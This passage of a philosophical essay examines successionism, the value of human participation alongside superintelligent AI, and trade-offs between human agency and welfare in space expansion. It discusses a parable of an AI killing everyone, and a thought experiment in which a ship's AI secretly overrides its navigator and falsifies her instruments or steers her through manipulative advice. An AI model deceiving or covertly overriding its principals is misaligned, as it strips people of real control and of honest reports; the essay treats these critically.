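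Shiller says that one natural way to disagree with him is to hold that human value cannot easily be replaced, though he finds it hard to see what the irreplaceable part could be, apart from naturalness. On Cohen's view, no such part is needed, because an existing thing can be worth keeping even when all its qualities could be found elsewhere.

### Successionists and the bootloader

Shiller's position is a gentle form of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. (Alexander uses the word in a narrower and harsher sense.) Some people in the AI industry have been blunter. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the method of training AI by reward. Sutton asks his audience to imagine that AIs take over and kill everyone, and wonders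 whether it is so bad "that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". He says that humans had many predecessors and that it is arrogant to think our form should last for ever.

The view that humans should remain present in the future need not be arrogant, since a person can object to being killed without believing that she is the final form of anything. Humans succeeded earlier species, but that does not make those species' extinction good.

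Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a New York Times account of an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page predicted that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and that the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist". But the minds best at winning a contest for resources may be no happier or wiser than the losers. Shiller's argument is much stronger because it relies on the successors having good lives.

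Musk's position is less clear. In 2014 he posted that he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but said this was increasingly probable. (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.) According to Arena's *The Silicon Man*, he repeated the remark in April 2025 without saying he hoped otherwise. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that by October 2026 he was saying that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still warned about the risks.

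In an interview that Tablet magazine released on December 1, Musk declined to reduce humanity to a bootloader for digital superintelligence. The Chinese news site Phoenix's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026) reports that his reason is one of engineering, since nobody has yet shown that such a system is reliable, whereas humans have proved themselves on Earth. He thinks people may be like a tribe of chimpanzees next to such machines but are still civilisation's most dependable safety net. This is an instrumental reason for keeping humans around, and it would no longer apply if the machines proved reliable.

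Musk sounds warmer towards humanity elsewhere in the same interview. In 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of excerpts, he sides with "team human" and suggests that an AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. An AI with that aim would be protecting human agency, and would have to keep some humans in existence to do so.

### Soares on strange minds

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Yudkowsky, expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it soon. He and Yudkowsky say they care about minds in general, including those that run on transistors and have values quite unlike ours, though readers sometimes take Soares for a defender of humans against all other minds. Both men want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, and would regard a civilisation locked into twenty-first-century values as dystopian.

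They disagree with the successionists about what would replace us. A superintelligence might not be conscious, and even a conscious one would probably not want to fill the galaxy with flourishing minds. In a parable by Soares, two engineers reassure each other that their AI will have complex goals. The AI then kills everyone, including the inhabitants of other planets, and covers galaxy after galaxy with intricate puppet shows. No two puppets speak the same lines, but nobody is watching, and the AI has never felt anything.

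The parable is aimed at people who think that any sufficiently intelligent successor would be worth having. Some humans care about strange minds, but most possible minds would not share that value. Someone who wants a future with many kinds of minds therefore has a reason to keep power away from an AI that would leave no room for the others.

People disagree about how likely such an outcome is. Today's AI systems learn from human writing and may pick up more of our concerns than Soares expects. His disagreement with Shiller is mostly about timing. Shiller assumes that designers will be able to choose what their artificial people are like, and Soares thinks nobody can do this yet. If designers could, his main objection would disappear. He and Yudkowsky would still condemn killing people to make room for better minds, and they hope for a future in which humans or their descendants live alongside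 new civilisations. They give no argument that humans must remain if everyone freely chose otherwise.

### Taking one's own side

Shiller compares attachment to humanity with favouring one's own race or sex, and asks readers to set it aside. The British philosopher Bernard Williams rejected this comparison in *The Human Prejudice*, a 2006 essay published after his death. He argued that people can prefer humans without thinking humans are important to the universe. Nothing is, because the universe has no point of view. Humans are important to humans, who weigh even the interests of other creatures from a human standpoint. He also noted that people openly give "she is a human being" as a reason for helping someone, while racists have usually felt they had to invent a further reason, such as a supposed lack of intelligence.

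Williams imagined benevolent aliens arriving with much more experience than we have of running peaceful societies. They have found that too much self-assertion by a species is destabilising, so they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and, as far as necessary, of some of their cultural peculiarities. Williams did not think people would be obliged on principle to help them, and he thought the only question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?"

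The aliens closely resemble an aligned superintelligence, and many readers will find the question compelling. But Peter Singer, who made the charge of speciesism famous, replied that people have asked the same question in wars and ethnic conflicts to stop others from thinking about whether their side was right. Williams's case also involves self-defence, where partiality is easiest to accept. Parents may pay for their own child's education when the money would do more good for a stranger's child, but they may not take the stranger's kidney. If partiality to humanity works the same way, it could justify spending resources on humans, and perhaps declining to create minds that would crowd them out, but not enslaving or deleting minds that already existed.

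Shiller would say that declining to create sentient AIs is also wrong if their lives would be much better than ours. But many people think no one is wronged by never existing. For people who hold this view, it matters a lot whether the decision comes before or after the first sentient AI exists. This is a further reason to take Yudkowsky's proposal about the first superintelligence seriously.

Williams addressed his question to human beings, so an AI would need some other reason to take our side. It could act on Frick's argument, which does not depend on belonging to the species, but it would then have to value any other minds with the same capacities. Otherwise it could favour humans only as their representative, much as a lawyer may press her client's claim to a field even if the neighbour needs the land more. But the people it represented, who include Page and Shiller, would not all give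 it the same instructions.

The comparison with a lawyer also fails if the superintelligence acting for humanity has no rival. People accept that a lawyer argues for one side because the other side can hire its own lawyer and a judge will hear them both. A superintelligence without a rival would argue the human case, decide it and enforce the result. Suppose that the energy of a star could either support a billion more humans or keep alive ten billion artificial people who already live there. Unless the superintelligence's makers had also told it to give weight to the artificial people, nobody with any power would speak for them.

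## Whether taking part keeps its worth when AI could do better

An AI that took humanity's side would still have to decide what to leave for people to do. Suppose it lets them steer a starship, though it could steer better itself. They are at the helm only because the AI allows it, and their work starts to look like a charade. Yudkowsky thought much the same of the little roles that the Culture's Minds give people. If the AI steers instead, people have no part in the voyage. So it can seem that nobody can play a real part in anything an AI does better.

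This argument moves too quickly from the claim that a choice is permitted to the conclusion that it is a charade. A father might let his daughter choose where the family goes on holiday, although he knows more about hotels and would choose better. If the family goes where she says, her choice is real. It would be a charade if he had already booked somewhere else and then talked her into choosing it. He could overrule her in both cases, so whether her choice is real depends on how he uses that power.

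### Being needed, making a difference and using a skill

Taking part in something can be worthwhile because things would go worse without the person, because what happens depends on her choices, or because she does something difficult well. Good jobs often offer all three, but some activities offer one without another. People need a blood donor with a very rare blood type, although giving blood takes no skill. A juror is easy to replace, but her vote may decide whether a man goes to prison. A pianist who plays alone at home exercises great skill, although little depends on it.

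A superintelligence's ability to do most work makes people unnecessary for it, but that ability alone doesn't take away their skill or influence. If an AI could overturn a jury's verdict but never would, a juror's vote would be as decisive as before. Pettit would still object that she votes only as long as the AI allows it. That is a serious complaint about her freedom, but her vote still determines whether the defendant goes to prison.

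### The navigator

In a hypothetical case, a ship is carrying 5,000 people to another star, and the AI on board has a route that takes 40 years. The ship's navigator, who has trained for a decade, works out a route that takes 43, and the AI flies it as she orders. Nobody needed her to do this. But if she had picked another route or star, the ship would have gone that way, and working out the course took everything she had learned.

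She can at best match the AI's travel time of 40 years, so any difference she makes to it is for the worse. But some of her decisions have no best answer. If people could live equally well on a warm ocean planet or on a cold one with better soil, her choice determines where their descendants will live without making anything worse.

Whether she makes things worse also depends on what she is compared with. The ship takes three years longer with her than it would with the AI, but she still brings 5,000 people safely to another star, which wouldn't happen if nobody did her job. Similarly, a doctor who sets a broken arm has done the patient some good even if a better doctor was free in the next room. But the patient might reasonably ask why he didn't get the better doctor, and the passengers might ask why the AI wasn't given her job.

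Now suppose the AI secretly corrects her. She makes 200 course decisions during the voyage, and whenever one would slow the ship down, the AI flies its own course and alters her instruments to match. It does this 30 times, so those 30 decisions change nothing. It is less clear whether the other 170 make a difference. The ship goes where she sends it, but the AI would have overridden her if she had chosen a slower course. As with Yudkowsky's topped-up income, the result no longer depends on what she does, except when she chooses between courses the AI considers equally good.

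The navigator may still deserve credit for the 170 courses she plotted well. In a 1969 paper, Harry Frankfurt imagined someone who stands ready to force a man to do a certain thing if the man shows any sign of deciding against it. The man decides to do it for his own reasons, so the other person never steps in. Frankfurt thought the man could be responsible even though he could not have done otherwise. The same reasoning would apply to the navigator, since she plotted those courses herself. But the secrecy also damages her skill. She never finds out about her 30 mistakes, so she cannot learn from them, and by the end of the voyage she thinks she is a much better navigator than she is.

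The navigator's position is quite different if the AI announces before departure that it will override her only when a course would probably destroy the ship, and that it will tell her each time. She then knows that her decisions can still add twenty years to the journey or take everyone to a worse planet. A learner driver whose instructor has a second brake pedal is in much the same position. The navigator does give up final responsibility for keeping everyone alive, and some navigators would miss it, but few passengers would want her to have it.

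Such a rule needs a numerical limit, because almost any slower route adds a little danger. An AI that blocked every added risk of death would end up choosing the whole course while claiming only to prevent disasters. It could instead announce that it will block courses with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the ship. That would leave her plenty of room, but it would also allow courses with an expected toll of up to five lives, so the passengers should have a say in setting the limit.

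### A life of games

If hardly anyone is needed, people might still live well by exercising skill. The philosopher Bernard Suits explored this in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a dialogue whose hero is the grasshopper from Aesop's fable, who would rather starve than work. The Grasshopper defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A game has a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the most efficient means, such as carrying the ball there, and players accept the rules because they make the activity possible. A mountain climber, for example, would refuse a helicopter ride (New Statesman, 2019).

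Suits then imagines a Utopia in which machines supply everything anyone could want. Ploughshares' *Sports in Utopia* explains that even carpentry becomes a game there, since a man who builds his own house could have had one by asking. Science also becomes a game once the machines have all the answers, because anyone who works one out himself has chosen not to look it up. Suits concludes that playing games is the ideal of existence, by which he means what people would do if there were nothing they had to do.

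But the book ends with the Grasshopper's vision of people who learn that all their work has been a game and decide that their lives are not worth living. Mitchell argues in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that this Utopia collapses almost as soon as Suits has imagined it. Research Outreach (2020) presents the philosopher Deborah Vossen's interpretation that such people must choose between delusion and oblivion unless they can find games magnificent enough to live for. If an AI invented fake jobs for them, it would be choosing delusion for them.

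John Danaher is more cheerful about the prospect. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he welcomes the end of work because he thinks work makes most people miserable, and he hopes they will invent games and explore virtual worlds instead. Unlike people in Nozick's tank, the players would know that they were playing, and the skills and friendships they developed would be real. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher discusses an objection by Christopher Yorke, who argues that nobody has a clear idea of what the games in Suits's Utopia would be like. If Yorke is right, we can't easily judge whether those games would be enough.

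### Bostrom on purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) considers a world in which human effort serves no practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that Bostrom regards the loss of jobs as the shallower problem. In what Bostrom calls "deep redundancy", people have no practical reason even to do things for themselves. Tiny robots could keep them fit while they slept, and brain editing could teach them a new language without study. In *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom compares practical needs to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together. He wonders what would give a life its shape without those needs.

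One of Bostrom's answers is artificial purpose, where people adopt a goal that includes limits on how they may reach it, as golfers do. He also thinks people would sometimes still be needed. If Ben cares about Anna, and Anna wants him to do something himself, no machine can do it for him. Scott Alexander finds this gimmicky. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom, he imagines one person pledging to be sad unless another climbs Everest. Bostrom admits that the bare example of Ben and Anna is a bit hokey, but more natural cases are common. Someone who asks her brother to speak at her wedding wants his own words, and a tradition does not continue if robots perform its rituals.

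Parenting may be another such case. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* uses it to illustrate Bostrom's worry that even activities people value in themselves can lose their appeal when nobody needs their help. A father might find putting his daughter to bed less rewarding if a robot could soothe her better. But she may want him rather than the robot, and then he is still needed. People can stay needed when they are themselves part of what someone wants. The navigator would be needed too if her passengers wanted a human to lead them, but they would have to want this for some reason other than giving her something to do, or she might feel that they were humouring her.

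Hammerton also describes a problem that Bostrom takes from Thaddeus Metz, whose theory of meaning in life requires people to actually produce something of value. If human effort is entirely redundant, it seems to produce nothing of value. Bostrom suggests that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough for a meaningful life. The example of the doctor who set the arm suggests a simpler answer, that redundant work can still do good as long as whoever could do it better holds back. But the work is then done less well than it could be, and somebody has to justify that.

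### The reply that games leave nothing behind

A chess game changes little once it is over, whereas the navigator's choice decides where thousands of people will be born. Many people want to do something that lasts, and a life of games seems to leave that wish unsatisfied.

Defenders of games can propose games with more serious consequences. Bostrom briefly mentions zones where the machines would not rescue anyone, so that climbing Everest would again be dangerous. These are the only passages in the book that Alexander liked without reservation, though he asks what should happen if a dying climber changes her mind and calls for help. Danger does not really meet the objection, because injury and death are not the kind of consequences people have in mind when they want to achieve something lasting.

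A better reply is that Suits's definition does not require games to be trivial. A crew that refuses the AI's course for the sake of the challenge is playing a game, even though the voyage ends with a colony. The crew would then have to justify playing it with 5,000 people on board. The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits's remark that in anything but a game, people regard needless obstacles as "decidedly irrational". A passenger who just wants to arrive would see the extra three years that way.

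People can also refuse the AI's course because they think the decision is theirs, not because they want a challenge. Members of an assembly vote for this reason, and they would be glad if voting were easier. Self-government is therefore not a game in Suits's sense, even when an AI could govern better, and people who value it will not accept a life of games as compensation for losing it.

### Chess and a Pokémon record

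Computers have played chess better than people for decades, and this has not put people off the game. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone can now beat anyone. Yet the website Chess.com, which opened in 2007, reported 100 million members in December 2022 and more than 200 million in 2025. These figures count accounts, many of them abandoned, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many of the newcomers.

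Chess players have mostly kept computers out of their games. In 2022, Magnus Carlsen suspected Hans Niemann of cheating, and the dispute made news around the world. Niemann denied cheating in their game. But in correspondence chess, where players have days to consider each move, the international federation allows computer help, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

Chess is a favourable case for human participation because nobody ever depended on chess moves for food or medicine. Even in games, though, some players mind that AI can beat them. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, explaining that even if he became number one, there was an entity he could not defeat. An AI can spoil a game for someone who wants to be the best, even if it never plays.

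Zhou describes watching a friend who did use AI. The friend prompted Claude to improve the tool-assisted speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a video game the friend had never run, and had a new world record after a couple of days. In this hobby, people use software to assemble the fastest possible sequence of button presses at leisure. *Load State* (ikuyo, 2026) describes this as "playing slowly and then playing it back". Machines have always been part of the hobby, so using Claude was not obviously cheating.

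Zhou's reaction was "I don't want this." His friend made a difference by starting the work that produced the record, but needed little of the skill that such records used to take. A club chess player, by contrast, has plenty of skill but almost no effect on the world. If the record seems hollower than the club player's best game, then making a difference may be worth little when all it takes is a request. Not all prompting is empty, though. Zhou admires a few artists who have made something original out of their exchanges with language models.

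The hobby looked healthy that autumn. Darkman425 (2026), also in *Load State*, counted 62 new publications on the site TASVideos in September. It is too early to tell whether people will keep spending months on a run if someone else can beat it by prompting an AI for a weekend. Zhou once wrote that, partly because of AI, his own artistic skills would always be minimal. He is still free to draw, but a beginner has less reason to practise when he can get a better picture by asking for one.

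### What an AI would have to refrain from

For the navigator's role to be real, the AI has to carry out her decisions even when it thinks its own are better. It must not secretly correct her or get its way by other means, of which a superintelligence would have many. It could word its advice so that she always took it, or pick, from ten thousand candidates, the one whose choices it had already predicted and liked. The AI would then have chosen the course even while following every order she gave, so somebody else has to appoint her.

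The AI may still give advice, because a navigator who could not ask it anything would do her job worse for no good reason. But on matters within her authority it should probably wait until she asks, because constant comments from something that is nearly always right would soon reduce her to approving its plans.

The AI also has to be honest about when it will step in and when it has done so. If she asks, it should tell her how much better it could do the job. She might still enjoy the role, as chess players enjoy the game knowing that their phones could beat them, though some people will think the knowledge spoils it. If she could enjoy her work only by believing that the ship needed her, an AI that protected this belief would be giving her the illusion of control. The passengers should know as well, since the three extra years affect them too.

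## Weighing a human role against welfare in space expansion

If a ship uses a human navigator instead of its more efficient AI, its 5,000 passengers must wait three more years. Anyone who thinks the navigator's role is worth having must say how long a wait it justifies. The same question arises on a far larger scale when people and AIs settle galaxies. Welfarists can answer it by adding up welfare. Pluralists need a way to compare welfare with the human role, and they also need to know how much keeping that role would reduce welfare.

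### What pluralists have to accept

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the British philosopher W. D. Ross asks readers to imagine two universes with equal amounts of pleasure, one where everyone is virtuous and one where everyone is vicious. Ross thought people would judge the first universe better, and he concluded that pleasure is not the only good. He listed four goods: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and happiness going to those who deserve it. The same test can be applied to human agency, which is not on his list. Two galaxies could have equal welfare even if the inhabitants decided how to settle the first and an AI decided how to settle the second. Someone who prefers the first, without assuming that its people are happier, has a reason to add agency to the list.

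Pluralists have to accept that even the right choice can involve a loss. A pluralist who decides the probe plan is best still gives up something that the extra welfare does not replace. By contrast, someone who swaps a ten-pound note for a twenty has nothing to regret, because the twenty can buy everything the ten could.

Pluralists can think that some goods matter more than others, and that ranking them is more than a matter of taste. Ross thought no amount of pleasure could equal any amount of virtue. But he had no formula for resolving conflicts between duties, and thought people must use their judgment in each case.

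Isaiah Berlin was more pessimistic. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he argued that human aims are many and competing, and that some have no common measure. He thought it a dangerous illusion that all good things must ultimately be compatible. If he was right, even a superintelligence's plan for the galaxy would have to give up something of value. It would still have to launch one fleet or another, so its designers would need some way of choosing.

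### Three plans and five ways of choosing

Suppose there are three plans. In the first, the AI sends only probes. In the second, a shared venture, people choose the main destinations, probes go ahead to build, and some people follow. In the third, human crews lead every expedition. The scores below are fictional, with welfare out of 100 and the human role out of 10. Each of the last three columns shows the welfare score plus the human role score multiplied by a weight, *w*.

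| Plan | Welfare | Human role | Total if *w* = 0.25 | Total if *w* = 2 | Total if *w* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shared venture | 97 | 6 | 98.5 | 109 | 145 |
| Human crews throughout | 70 | 10 | 72.5 | 90 | 150 |

A welfarist looks only at the first column of scores and chooses the probes. That choice is correct if only welfare matters and the scores include all of it.

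The weight *w* is the number of welfare points someone would give up for one more point of human role. The shared venture scores 3 points lower than probes on welfare and 6 points higher on role, a loss of half a point of welfare for each point of role gained. Human crews score 27 points lower than the shared venture on welfare and only 4 points higher on role, a loss of 6.75 points for each point gained. So probes come out best if *w* is below 0.5, the shared venture if it is between 0.5 and 6.75, and human crews if it is above 6.75.

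One reason to weigh human role against welfare at a constant rate is that planners who don't can lose some of one without gaining any of the other. Suppose they give up 5 points of welfare to gain 1 point of human role on one planet, then give up 1 point of human role on another planet to gain 1 point of welfare. They end up with the same amount of human role and 4 fewer points of welfare.

The shared venture is best over a wide middle range of weights only because of the scores we assigned, so that range doesn't show it is a safe compromise. If its welfare score were 60 instead of 97, human crews would score higher on both welfare and the human role, and the shared venture wouldn't be the best option at any positive weight. The weight also has meaning only relative to the scales. If we scored the role out of 100, the two thresholds would fall to 0.05 and 0.675 even though nobody's values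 had changed.

Some people would prefer to set a minimum for the human role. If the minimum is 5, the shared venture has the most welfare of the plans that qualify. A minimum makes sense if agency is something people need enough of, as they need enough food, and it also limits the damage when an AI misjudges welfare. *More than machines*, in The Space Review, urges mission planners to treat human presence as a requirement and to push back against cost-benefit analyses that always favour robots. But a planner would have to reject a plan that scores 99 for welfare and 4.9 for the human role in favour of one that scores 20 and 5. An AI searching through millions of plans would also have no reason to give people more than the minimum.

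If the human role has absolute priority, crews rank first, because no gain in welfare can make up for any loss of role. Ross ranked virtue above pleasure in the same way. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gave basic liberties priority over economic gains, but only once a society was well enough off for people to make real use of them. Without such a condition, a planner would have to prefer a miserable colony with scores of 1 and 6.1 to the shared venture. Welfare would also hardly ever matter, because it could only break ties in role, and almost every decision affects people's role at least slightly. Requiring welfare of at least 90 before giving priority to the role would avoid this and make the shared venture the best choice again.

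The two scores can also be multiplied. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) suggests thinking of the future's value as a product of many factors, so that one very low score can ruin an otherwise excellent future. Multiplying gives 0 for probes, 582 for the shared venture and 700 for crews, so crews win. But people on Earth would still run their own lives under the probe plan, so perhaps its role score should not be zero. If we add 10 points to every role score, the products become 1,000, 1,552 and 1,400, and the shared venture wins. Because the ranking depends on where zero is set, anyone who multiplies must first decide what would count as humans having no role at all.

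### When neither plan is better

A person may think hard about the probes and the shared venture and still not know which is better. Even so, the two plans may not be equally good, as the philosopher Ruth Chang shows with a simple test in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002). If the plans were exactly equal, a small improvement to either should make it the better one. Suppose the AI finds a way to raise the welfare of the probe plan from 100 to 101. If the person still can't say which plan is better, the plans were not equal before.

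A human role and welfare may still be comparable. In Chang's example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative than the other, and a slightly better Michelangelo would not clearly have surpassed Mozart. But Mozart was certainly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and if we imagine that sculptor improving by small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one small step makes comparison impossible. Chang concludes that two things can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. John Broome has argued that many such cases are vague, so it may be indeterminate which of the two is better, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man is bald.

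Both accounts allow a range of acceptable weights. If every weight from 0.3 to 0.8 is reasonable, the shared venture is worth between 98.8 and 101.8, so neither it nor the probes, which are worth 100, is clearly better. The crewed plan is worth at most 78, so it is worse than both at every weight in the range. Someone can therefore be quite unsure how much human agency matters and still be sure that a particular plan gives up too much for it.

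Chang thinks that people facing options on a par can commit themselves to one, and so help make themselves people for whom it is right. If the reasons did not settle the matter, a superintelligence could not discover which option humanity ought to choose. It could ask people to choose, as it might ask the couple unsure about having a child. Someone who places no value on choosing could reply that tossing a coin would do as well, and Chang's account of comparison does not by itself refute this.

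### When the parts do not add up

A weighted sum also assumes that a given increase in the human role is worth the same whatever else is going on. Moore's principle of organic wholes casts doubt on this. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), he thought that although a crime and the pain of the criminal's punishment are both bad, the two together might be less bad than the crime alone.

The value of human participation could similarly depend on its context. Steering a ship full of volunteers seems worth more than steering a ship full of conscripts, even if the steering is equally skilful. A settlement that people and AIs planned together might also have value that we would miss if we scored its comfort and politics separately. With a weight of 0.4, the shared venture scores 99.4 and loses narrowly to the probes, but the venture wins if the cooperation itself adds 2 points.

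Anyone can rescue a favourite plan by claiming that it forms a whole worth more than its parts. To guard against this, people should say what earns the extra value before they see the totals, and then apply the same standard elsewhere. If cooperation between humans and AI is valuable on a distant planet, it should also have some value in a factory on Earth.

### What waiting costs

People take longer to make decisions than an AI does, so a shared venture would probably start later. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how much delay matters to someone who wants as many good lives as possible. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars, and assumed that an average star could support ten billion people. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible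 lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters far more than speed for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, even though the argument seems to favour launching at once. Galaxies last for billions of years, so waiting ten million years uses up less than 1 percent of the time available. Reducing the risk that humanity never settles space by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years.

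Delay also puts some places permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) estimates that about three of the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach become unreachable each year. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, so a delay of a million years would lose about 0.02 percent of it, and a delay of a billion years about 20 percent. These figures assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion keeps accelerating.

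If the welfare score in the three-plan example is proportional to the volume that people or AIs can reach, a thousand years of debate would reduce the score by 0.00002 points out of 100. The shared venture's loss of 3 points would take a delay of about 150 million years, so ordinary human slowness cannot explain it.

However, expressing the value of a human role as a percentage may make the pluralist's case look stronger than it is. If the role has a fixed value, even one equal to a trillion good lives, then on Bostrom's figures a single second of delay loses more value than the role adds. If human participation instead makes every settlement 1 percent better, it is worth a delay of about 50 million years. So a pluralist has to decide whether the value of the human role grows with the size of the civilisation. It plausibly does for someone who values each self-governing town, but this is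 less clear for someone who only wants humanity to have some part in the expansion.

The loss also looks very different to people who think that nobody is worse off for never having existed. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, explains that on this view failing to create happy people is no loss, although he finds the strict version implausible. The trillions of lives then don't count, which leaves mainly the interests of people who exist anyway. Bostrom points out that this can make speed more important. A woman of seventy might live to benefit from advanced technology if it came soon, but would be dead if it came in fifty years. That would be a reason to develop medicine quickly, but not necessarily to send the fleet sooner.

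### Costs that never end

A late start causes a one-time loss, but a plan that always gives people slower ships or less productive land keeps causing losses. The crewed plan's biggest losses are of this lasting kind. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* similarly distinguishes the losses from delayed expansion from those of failed or flawed expansion.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked out how a civilisation might send self-copying machines to every galaxy it could reach. They took 30 grams as a reasonable mass for the part that arrives, including its AI and manipulator arms. It might land on an asteroid and use the material there to build more machines. Launching the whole project would take about six hours of the Sun's energy output. They note that a ship carrying human couples, life support and a factory could also reproduce itself, but it would weigh thousands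 of tons.

A ship of 3,000 tons is a hundred million times as heavy as the 30-gram machine. If launch energy rose in proportion to mass, sending a ship in place of each machine would take about 70,000 years of the Sun's output. A galaxy of a hundred billion stars like the Sun gives off that much energy in less than half a minute, so people who had already settled the Milky Way might have enough energy to send the ships.

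Speed is a more serious problem. The amount of matter a civilisation can reach rises with the cube of its speed, so Ord calculates that travelling at 10 percent of light speed would put only a thousandth as much within reach as travelling near light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg consider probes launched at 50, 80 and 99 percent of light speed. If probes could travel at 80 percent but heavy crewed ships only at 50, an expansion that relied on crews everywhere would reach about a quarter as much matter as the probes could. Ord also thinks journeys between groups of galaxies would be especially difficult for biological humans, since a spacecraft would have to survive for millions of years.

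A shared venture avoids most of this loss, because probes can go to the distant galaxies while people travel within our own. Humans could even keep the entire Milky Way for themselves. If all galaxies were equally useful, the AI would lose no more than the expansion of the universe puts out of reach in about four months. If people instead received 1 percent of all reachable galaxies and got half as much welfare from them as the AI would, the lasting loss would be 0.5 percent, the same as from a delay of about 25 million years.

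A veto could mean giving up much more than land. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the maximum distance that anyone can travel, about 16.6 billion light years, as a fixed allowance, and every stage of a mission that takes time uses some of it. Suppose every settlement must report to Earth and wait for permission before acting. The outward journey, the report and the reply each cover the same distance, so even at the speed of light a reply can reach only settlements within a third of the maximum. A sphere with a third of the radius has one twenty-seventh of the volume, so the rule would leave more than 96 percent of the reachable universe unused, or controlled by machines that had acted without permission.

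Humanity could reduce this drawback by agreeing on general rules before the launch, but nobody could then correct a mistake in the rules for the most distant settlements. Alternatively, some people could go along and hold the veto themselves. Over millions of light years, only people on the spot can make timely decisions, so defenders of self-government have a reason other than adventure to send crews. But each settlement would then govern itself, and humanity as a whole would no longer choose a common course.

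### Would abundance remove the conflict?

If the roughly ten billion people on Earth divided the reachable galaxies equally, each would get two. With so much available, it may seem absurd to worry about the efficiency of a few human crews.

Whether it is absurd to let humans run half the reachable stars badly depends on how much good further resources do. Bostrom remarks that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. Suppose welfare levels off once an AI has half the reachable stars. Then however badly humans ran the other half, no one's welfare would be lower than if the AI had run both. Or suppose welfare rises by the same amount each time resources double. Going from one star to 10²¹, Ord's lower estimate for the reachable universe, takes about 70 doublings. Giving up half the stars would undo one doubling and lose about 1.4 percent of the gain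 in welfare.

But if welfare is the sum of how well all lives go, there is no reason for it to level off. A second galaxy of happy people adds as much as the first, so whenever humans manage a star less well than the AI would, the result is fewer or worse lives. Bostrom doubts that even one person's welfare must level off, since future technology might turn resources into greater mental powers and a much longer life.

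MacAskill and Moorhouse's *No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who live on Earth or beyond as they choose. All are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else, and Earth is a natural paradise. The paper argues that if scale matters, a galaxy's worth of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation confined to one solar system, though most people would probably call the common-sense utopia good enough.

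MacAskill and Moorhouse count a future as less than half as good as the best feasible one if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction would be better than having the lesser future for certain. Many people would refuse to gamble a happy civilisation of a hundred billion on a coin toss. If they still refuse after thinking it through, they do not value the future in proportion to its size, and keeping a human role need not make the future much worse by their standards. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that their conclusion is not intuitively obvious, but they find it surprisingly hard to construct a plausible moral view that is easily satisfied, and they think most views are "fussy" about what counts as a nearly ideal future.

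A comment in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* points out that a future with one hundred-thousandth of the value of the best one need not be bleak, because our own world with all its pain removed might be worth no more than that. Everyone could still have a wonderful life even if we gave up most of what is possible.

Abundance can also make disagreement about values worse. Today, hedonists and people who think more than pleasure matters in itself mostly agree about how to help someone, because money, health and education are useful on either view. A very advanced civilisation could create what *No Easy Eutopia* calls "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. Using a galaxy for anything else might be a terrible waste if only experience matters, but filling it with such beings might lose almost everything worth having if autonomy matters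 too. The potential loss from acting on the wrong view grows with the number of galaxies.

People who want only a few self-governing worlds could easily reach a deal with a hedonist, who would keep nearly all the resources. A deal would not be as easy for people who want humanity to decide what happens everywhere, because more resources do not create more final authority to divide. If the hedonist wants to fill distant galaxies with happiness machines and they want to forbid it, they would still disagree after discovering more galaxies.

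### Should people go at all?

Much of the debate about astronauts concerns what humans and robots can do now. The Hustle's *Will astronauts become obsolete?*, a report on Donald Goldsmith and Martin Rees's book *The End of Astronauts*, gives some of the costs. The Perseverance rover's mission to Mars cost about $2.75 billion, while a human base on the Moon would cost more than $100 billion. Astronauts made five repair visits to the Hubble Space Telescope at about $1 billion each, and NASA could have built about seven telescopes for the same money.

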